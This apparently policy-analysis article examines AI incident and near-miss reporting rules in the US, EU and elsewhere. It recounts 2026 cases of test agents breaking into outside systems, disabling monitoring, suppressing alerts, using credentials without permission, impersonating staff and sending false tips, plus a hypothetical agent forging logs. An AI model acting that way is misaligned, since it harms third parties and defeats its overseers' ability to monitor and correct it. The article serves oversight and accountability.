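Even so, few participants shared much through the government's main channel, the Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which lets computers exchange threat information directly. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that only 2 of 188 participants sent any information in 2017 and 9 of 252 in 2018, while the rest only received it.

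The inspector general's later audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives the figures for both government and private participants:

| Year | Participants | Items of threat information shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

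The totals depended heavily on a few contributors. The Record reported that most of the fall by 2022 happened because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one cybersecurity company that had joined that March. It supplied 89% of the information in the collection open to all participants.

Legal fear can't explain all of this. In 2017 and 2018 the government had no dedicated staff to run the programme, and some participants struggled with incompatible file formats. The inspector general asked 17 participants about the quality of the information, and 11 said it lacked the context they needed to act on it. A company may see little point in contributing to a feed it doesn't find useful.

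These figures also don't cover everything the Act protects, because companies swap warnings privately and through industry groups, where auditors can't easily count them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the Act had helped sharing, and the IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024. Protection probably helped companies that already wanted to share, but it didn't persuade many others to send information to the government.

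### What happened when the protection lapsed?

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. Since then it has survived on short extensions:

- On 12 November 2025 Congress revived it until 30 January 2026.
- It lapsed again for several days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) recounts, before a funding bill of 3 February extended it to 30 September.
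- Another stopgap then moved the date to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.
- On 8 December House leaders introduced a bill that would extend it once more, as part of a package to fund the government through 19 March (Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

Most of Congress seems to want a longer renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. He wants to add a ban on government pressure over what people post on social media, which has little to do with sharing threats. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked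 Congress to renew the protections through 2035.

The lapses are a rough test of how much the protection matters. About a month into the first one, a senior US cybersecurity official said sharing between industry and the government was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call a year later that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share.

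Neither man offered figures, and both had an interest in showing that their networks were holding up. Companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection, perhaps retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed. The test is therefore better evidence about a short interruption than about permanent repeal. Still, companies that already had the software, the contacts and the habit of sharing didn't stop as soon as their legal protection expired.

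Daniel's point about newcomers is probably the more important one for AI. A developer deciding whether to set up a reporting system would have to tell its lawyers that the protection might expire in a few months. Lawsuits can come years later, so developers would also need to know that reports made while the protection was in force would stay protected if it lapsed.

### Does leniency work if nobody is likely to find out?

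There is no good evidence that companies report themselves when the penalty is reduced, at least when they have something serious to hide. The clearest success is the American leniency policy for cartels, where any member of a cartel could expose the rest. Short and Toffel found more self-reporting among polluters that had recently dealt with regulators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered companies broad protection for sharing information but set no penalty for silence, and most participants in the government's programme received information without sending any.

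This doesn't prove that leniency fails without a threat, because the best test would involve violations that nobody discovers, and researchers can't easily study those. Short and Toffel's finding on immunity suggests that a better offer does bring in more reports, but regulators could inspect all the facilities they studied, so the offer added to an existing threat.

The more the penalty is reduced, the smaller the chance of getting caught needs to be for a company to report itself. In the EPA example, the factory reports if that chance is above 20%. If the EPA also let it keep the $50,000 it had saved, reporting would cost nothing, and even a tiny chance of discovery would be enough. But that would be the full amnesty Kaplow and Shavell warned against, and factories would have less reason to make their repairs on time.

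That trade-off is less troubling for a near miss that broke no law, since the developer may not have saved any money illegally. But the developer with the open link may also have less reason to report than a cartel member does, because it may face no official penalty, whereas the cartel member can seek immunity from a large fine and prison for its managers.

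## What must AI developers report now, and do near misses count?

The developer with the open link could almost certainly keep quiet without breaking any AI law. As of December 2026, California and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Those rules mostly apply only after a death, an injury or other serious damage. In October the White House declared that reporting was mandatory for every AI company, but it cited no law requiring it. Three US agencies have defined an AI near miss in non-binding guidance.

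### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

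The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Tampering or theft.** Someone gets at a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- **Catastrophe.** A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done so in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.
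- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception.** A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

The first three require actual harm. The fourth doesn't, so it is the only part of the law that could cover a near miss. If an agent forged its logs to hide an attempt to get into a power grid's controls, its developer might have to report it even if there was no outage. But the deception must make a catastrophe noticeably more likely, and an agent's lie about having skipped a test doesn't do that.

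The penalties are small for the companies that can be fined. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, and a company just over that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Smaller developers have the same duty to report.

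In California, the public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, which slightly raises the chance that someone will discover an incident a developer didn't report.

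The state could also learn of a near miss through a developer's risk summaries. Large developers must regularly send summaries to the same office of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A careful developer might mention a recent near miss there, but the law doesn't require developers to list individual events.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

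California officials said that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

"Loss of control" describes the breach well in ordinary English, but it doesn't count as one under the statute because nobody died or was injured. No one reported damage approaching $1 billion, either.

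The remaining category is deception, where OpenAI's position is weaker. The company was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it could not easily argue that it had designed the test to bring out deception. It has also disclosed that agents could disable its monitoring. Still, the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, which is different from slipping past a barrier, and that their behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no breakout so far has "clearly met that bar". A broad reading of the fourth category could support the opposite conclusion, but a developer deciding whether to report itself has little reason to adopt that reading.

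The breach was an incident, not a near miss, because the agents entered another company's systems. If a breach like this falls below the reporting threshold, a near miss will almost always fall below it too.

GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents from the developers themselves, the companies their agents broke into, outside researchers and government evaluators. It sees this as a sign of gaps in the reporting rules. This is reasonable but not conclusive for California, where reports are confidential and the first summary isn't due until 2027, so developers could have filed reports that nobody outside the state government knows about.

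### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Both use "essentially the same definition" of an incident as California, according to Fischer and Presta, so they won't capture many more events.

The overlap still means extra work. If a developer discovers a reportable incident at noon on Monday 4 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require a report by noon on Thursday and California by 19 January. The developer will probably write one report for the earliest deadline and correct it later.

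New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of a developer's technical controls. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to meet that definition, and so would some near misses. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after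 agreeing with lawmakers to bring it close to California's law.

The narrower version is easier to apply, because it is usually obvious whether someone has been injured, whereas two honest engineers could disagree about whether a strange log entry shows an increased risk of mass death. But a threshold based on harm makes the duty to report depend partly on luck. An agent that crashes a hospital's computers overnight might injure a patient or just inconvenience the staff, and the lesson for other developers would be the same.

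GovAI recommends that lawmakers add near misses to the state and EU rules, and make sure they cover models that are still being trained or tested, or are used only inside the company. The second change matters because several of the recent breakouts happened during tests.

### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act covers more developers than California's law and allows much larger fines. Its reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

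Article 55 requires the developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

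The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss leads to none of these, so the Act doesn't require a report.

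"Without undue delay" is vague, and a voluntary Code of Practice turns it into deadlines. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they are complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The time allowed for a first report depends on what happened, and it runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | First report due within |
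|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code mentions near misses but does not require developers to report them in their own right. A near miss can be a reason for a developer to reconsider whether its safety framework is adequate, or to update the model report it gives the AI Office. The AI Office might therefore learn of a near miss later, if the developer decides that the event undermined its earlier case for the model's safety.

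### Was the Hugging Face breach a serious incident under EU law?

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the breach, but Fischer and Presta explain that it's unclear whether the Act required it to. The breach didn't kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. It arguably did no serious harm to property and infringed no fundamental right, in which case the Act doesn't cover it.

The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, which treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code gives these breaches their own five-day deadline. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a voluntary code can't add to the four results in the Act. A court could still decide that a break-in counts as serious harm to property, or that it "indirectly" led to a violation of data protection rights if the agents saw personal information.

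A second difficulty is that the agents were being tested. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market". But the Commission says in its guidelines that a model's life begins with its main training run, and it expects developers of the riskiest models to manage the dangers from then on. If the exemption applied to every unreleased model, the reporting duty would not cover most of the events that have worried governments this year.

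OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the wording of the Act alone did not require it to report. But not reporting would have been harder to defend as a signatory of the Code, which expects a report of a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody was hurt.

Few other countries have anything comparable. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment combines the two in a single indicator, so it doesn't show how many countries have a system for near misses.

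### What does US federal law require?

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella describe several broader laws that could still apply, depending on the consequences:

- **Investors.** A company whose shares trade publicly must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
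- **Personal data.** All 50 states require companies to tell people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Federal rules add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.
- **Deception.** The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about safety, including by concealing known weaknesses.

None of these covers near misses well. A developer that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investors or consumers lost anything. Merken and Scarcella report that a bill in Congress would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would come much closer to covering near misses, but it was still a proposal in September.

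The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in critical industries to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These requirements are not yet in force. CISA had expected to finish the detailed rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

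Even when the rule takes effect, it will mainly apply to victims. If an AI agent broke into an electricity company, the company would have to report it. The Act also deliberately excludes near misses. The usual federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that "actually or imminently" jeopardise information or a computer system, but for this reporting duty Congress left out events that do so "imminently, but not actually".

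### The White House's October statement

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, announced that developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Anthropic had just told the task force about several incidents. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's real website. The department processed none of them.

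The task force's leaders insisted that the process was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reproduce the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and note that it doesn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. The statement also doesn't define an incident, and its only deadline is "immediately".

The demand has no obvious legal basis. The statement cites no statute. It calls reporting "a critical national security obligation" and refers to a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading AI companies. This is probably the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed in late September, which promised several layers of controls and audits. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called the accord "morally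 binding", and a moral commitment normally can't be enforced in court. The accord also can't bind companies that never signed it, yet the task force applied its demand to all of them. A legal duty to report would normally need an act of Congress, a regulation issued under one, or a contract.

A developer might obey anyway, because companies know from the June restrictions on Anthropic's models that the government can hurt them without a reporting law. But under that sort of pressure, a developer has little idea what it must report or what will happen to it after it reports.

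The task force also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with "the entities involved and the public", which is close to the opposite of NASA's system for pilots. But a month earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration's framework for overseeing advanced models included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models.

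A proper federal reporting system may follow. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, the job of designing one. Stan writes that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. It could easily include near misses if Michael asked for them. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, and it has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

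### Control incidents and control near-misses

The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published much more careful definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies were CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

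The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these limits to keep the agent to its task or to ensure human oversight, but needn't have stated them explicitly.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent follows it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent uses a colleague's password without being told to, because its own doesn't work, the action is uninstructed.

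An agent can cause a control incident without affecting anyone outside the company or touching another computer, for example by switching off its own monitoring inside the developer's laboratory. The agencies also include events that have little to do with hacking, such as unauthorised payments or messages to outsiders. Anthropic's visa applications fit the agencies' definition well, but California's definition doesn't obviously cover them.

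A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The open link would qualify because anyone who knew about it could have foreseen that the agent might try an outside address.

That definition is broad, perhaps too broad for a reporting duty. A developer running thousands of tests could find a foreseeable risk in every badly configured one. The agencies partly address this by advising developers to set criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near misses. They list severity scoring as an area for future work, so for now each developer must decide what is serious.

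NSA (2026) announced the practices with a simpler definition of control incidents, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer could take this to exclude events contained inside its own laboratory. The full definition is better for learning from mistakes because it includes failures that happened to be contained.

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They should also set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents to them. A near miss may have no affected parties, leaving only the government and the public to inform. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but all ten are voluntary.

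### An agent stopped just in time

In another version of the open link example, the agent does find the link, picks out a real company's server and writes a command to log in to it. A monitor stops the agent one second before the command runs. Nothing has left the developer's network, and the agent hasn't broken any control.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline and recipient | Largest fine | Does the stopped agent count? |
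|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days (24 hours if lives are at risk); Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours; state authorities | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
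| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | 2 to 15 days; AI Office | None of its own | No separate report, but perhaps a review of the safety framework |
| White House statement | All AI companies | Immediately; the government, those affected and the public | None stated | Unclear |
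| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Nobody (voluntary) | Affected parties, the government and the public | None | Yes, as a control near-miss |

The broader federal duties wouldn't apply either. The event exposed no personal data, and few investors would care about a command that never ran.

Small changes to the story would alter some of the answers. If the agent had switched off a filter to find its way out, the agencies would probably class the event as a control incident, even though the monitor stopped it in time. If it had also forged its logs to hide its actions, California's deception category might apply, and the developer's lawyers would have to judge whether the forgery showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the monitor had failed and the agent had entered the server, the developer would have been in much the same position as OpenAI in July, when California officials decided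 that the law did not require a report.

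## What happened to AI developers whose incidents came out in 2026?

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, although California officials didn't think state law required it to report. Less than four months later, California sued the company. A rival with an undisclosed incident of its own might conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet.

The breach itself is a poor guide to what a developer risks by publishing a near miss, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and hired investigators. But California's attorney general also cited later disclosures by OpenAI about events that no outsider could have seen, and those are a better guide to the risk.

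### Six cases and their dates

In the table, "detected" means the date when the company running the AI agent noticed what it had done.

| Case | Happened | Detected | Told those affected | Became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
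| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | About a month before OpenAI told the government | September | By 23 September | Unclear; the government had heard from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's model and 20 US visa applications | May (one) and August (19) | No date given | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic, without naming the State Department; Axios named it |
| Anthropic's model and the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | Anthropic |
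| Google's Gemini and three companies | No date given | No date given | No date given | Nearly two months later | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| Trajectory Labs' agents and Epoch AI's website | October | October | No date given | 13 November | Both organisations |

### How OpenAI's part in the breach came out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company had records of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose model was responsible.

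According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face about some exposed login details. On 20 July it concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and told Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports that the company realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. KQED also reports that Hugging Face had shut down the attack days before OpenAI made the connection.

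OpenAI did not find out about the attack until a week after it ended, but it then told the victim the same day and the public the next day.

OpenAI's first announcement (2026) gave few details. On 28 July Reuters reported that the agents had also used the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, which hosts other companies' software. The same day, OpenAI added that its models had got into four accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted this brief update with the 23 pages Hugging Face had published, and described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to say more.

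OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That left out several earlier warnings, although OpenAI described them in its own report:

- Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to.
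- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop, a decision highlighted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, told the software's maker about the weakness the next day and resumed testing on 7 July.

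These were incidents rather than near misses because the agents crossed limits that OpenAI had set. But if the agents had stopped there, probably nobody outside OpenAI would have learned what they did. The software's maker would have known about a flaw in its product, but other developers would have had no reason to check their own tests. OpenAI conceded in August that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

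### Slower disclosures

OpenAI took much longer to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. Fischer and Presta report that it waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed an inbox meant for the general public. It later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

A company can have an honest reason to wait, since an early account may be wrong. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face needed several corrections and additions within a week. But Australia could not check its own systems or warn anyone while OpenAI was confirming its facts.

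Google took even longer to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October and published an account of several incidents the next day (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The account didn't name the systems involved. The department said its systems were intact.

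In another of those incidents, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. According to Hoefer, the police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, so faster reporting could have shortened the delay by a week or two at most. Better monitoring could have prevented the rest of the delay, which came before Anthropic knew what its model had done.

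The smallest case came from two organisations that don't build frontier models. In October Trajectory Labs, which tests AI agents for other companies, gave some agents an impossible task. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break in and posed as Epoch's staff. Nobody was harmed. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator required them to. Trajectory even described a gap in supervision that opened when a manager went on medical leave.

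Neely admits that both had reputations to protect, but he thinks they were open because each was certain the other would publish. That puts Trajectory in the position of a cartel member who knows that someone else holds the evidence.

### Investigations, apologies and a lawsuit

The Hugging Face breach brought OpenAI by far the most trouble. Iowa's attorney general led a group of states that demanded records about the company's unreleased models, safety policies and testing. According to Forkast, their letter warned OpenAI of possible sanctions if it failed to preserve documents. The group had 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. One of them, Alabama, then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)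 announced on 24 August.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The company replied that he appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesman also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since July, Boone reported.

Accounts differ on how far European officials have gone. Fischer and Presta, citing an October Euronews article, write that the EU's AI Office found OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. The Next Web, covering the same news, said the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. But according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of both companies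 as soon as that month.

These accounts are consistent if the October inquiry was preliminary, because the Commission can question a company before it opens formal proceedings. In that case, both companies had been answering questions since the autumn, but neither was yet under formal investigation when Bloomberg published its story.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that his government was planning tougher action on AI by November. That could affect every developer operating in Australia, including those not involved in the breach.

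When Anthropic published its account on 9 October, the White House responded the same day by telling all AI companies, including Anthropic's rivals, to disclose their incidents. Only Anthropic had been embarrassed by that point.

### What California's complaint rests on

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it endangers the community at large. It also alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and deceptive business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from its allegedly risky practices.

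He did not sue under the main federal anti-hacking law. Fischer and Presta explain that this law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

The opening pages of the complaint set out three main accusations:

- **Unsafe testing.** OpenAI knew that its models could be destructive and deceptive, but tested them in a flawed environment without enough oversight. It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out.
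- **Misleading promises.** OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant watch.
- **Obstruction.** OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and wouldn't give details of every incident it knew about.

None of these accusations is about OpenAI disclosing the breach, or disclosing it too late. Bonta mentions that the company took days to realise what had happened, but he cites this as evidence of poor monitoring.

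The accusation about promises might lead cautious lawyers to advise developers to say less about safety, because a developer that had never boasted about its safeguards would be harder to sue for deception. That would be a loss, although customers and regulators would probably still insist on some information.

Much of Bonta's evidence, however, seems to have come from OpenAI. The company had published an account of the missed warnings in August. In early October it reported that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and about a month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Boone reports that Bonta cited both. OpenAI had also told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann,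 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" at his press conference.

These are still allegations, and a court has yet to test them.

### Was OpenAI punished for speaking up?

Some developers may read the lawsuit as a punishment for candour and conclude that it would be sensible to publish less. OpenAI named itself within a day of making the connection, published a long report, and gave time and access to an outside review, and its own words were then quoted against it in court.

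OpenAI's disclosures didn't start the investigations. Alabama issued its subpoena two days before OpenAI published the technical report, and California announced its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the problem with its monitoring. The disclosures may have strengthened the lawsuit, though.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July revealed whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, which Hugging Face hadn't known. OpenAI probably couldn't have kept that secret for long. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack, help from outside specialists and the attention of law enforcement. Reuters found the Modal connection within a week of the announcement. OpenAI's staff would also have known, and some might have talked.

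With the invented losses used earlier (40 from reporting, 200 from being exposed after hiding something), a developer should report if the chance of exposure is more than 20%. After 16 July, OpenAI's chance of exposure was surely well above that. The lawsuit may have made the loss from reporting larger than the company expected, but staying silent could have added a cover-up to the other allegations in Bonta's complaint.

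The rival explanation is that officials punished OpenAI for its conduct and for delay. The part about conduct fits the complaint well. The part about delay does not fit the other cases:

| Case | Time taken to disclose after detection | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 1 day to the victim, 2 to the public | State investigations, California's lawsuit and European inquiries |
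| OpenAI and Medicare | About a month to the government | A rebuke from the prime minister and plans for tougher action |
| Anthropic and the police | 1 or 2 weeks to the police | Criticism from the police |
| Google and three companies | Nearly 2 months to the public | Not named in California's lawsuit or in the reported plans for formal EU investigations |

Severity explains officials' responses better than delay does. If officials had cared mainly about delay, Google would have fared worst and OpenAI would have been treated leniently over Hugging Face. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents had spent more than two days attacking a company that much of the AI industry relies on. OpenAI was also an obvious target because at least eight other states were already suing it over ChatGPT. There are too few cases to separate these explanations cleanly, and officials may still act against Google.

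Delay made things worse for OpenAI in Australia. The company apologised for how it had told the government about the breach, whose direct effects were minor by the prime minister's own account. A prompt phone call to the right department might have avoided much of the anger.

Anthropic's visa applications are the clearest sign that disclosure can harm a developer. The published accounts give no sign that the State Department had noticed anything odd about the 20 forms, which began arriving in May, so Anthropic might well have avoided any consequences by saying nothing. After it disclosed them, it drew a public demand from the White House within a day and, two months later, faced the prospect of a formal European investigation into its escaped agents.

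The penalty for Anthropic has been mild so far. The White House named no sanctions, and an investigation may end without a fine. The company also could not be sure that the incident would stay secret, because the forms were on a government computer.

### Did anyone gain from being open?

OpenAI earned some goodwill from Hugging Face, the victim of its incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he was grateful for the collaboration and that AI safety would be solved in the open. OpenAI published his remarks at the end of its own announcement, so they aren't an impartial verdict. OpenAI had also given Hugging Face access to its models for defensive security work.

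Hugging Face had described the attack five days earlier, but OpenAI was the first to explain its own part in it. OpenAI could therefore say that the models had been trying to score well on a test, before anyone could suggest that the company had attacked Hugging Face deliberately.

It is much harder to say whether candour brought in any business. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, in the same month, and the new model would be at least as likely as the disclosure to explain any later change in sales. A bank choosing an AI supplier might admire OpenAI's technical report and still buy from a company that had not had such a breach.

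The developers seem to have gained little trust from regulators. The AI Office thought OpenAI had told it too little, and Bonta dismissed the blog posts as self-serving. Epoch and Trajectory did better. Epoch used its account to propose that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it and report fully afterwards. The proposal may give Epoch some influence over how others run such tests.

### Why developers went back through their logs

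Developers found most of the known cases by searching old records, which they began doing after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had to reconstruct what its agents had done in July. By 28 July, it had extended its review to other tests and found a few more accounts that its models had used without permission. The company said it would keep notifying the services involved. Anthropic began its own review after reading about OpenAI's breach.

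OpenAI then faced growing pressure to publish what it found. Researchers wanted to know more, state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records, and after 9 October the White House was demanding disclosure from everyone. A company that expects investigators to read its files has less to gain by omitting an incident from its public account.

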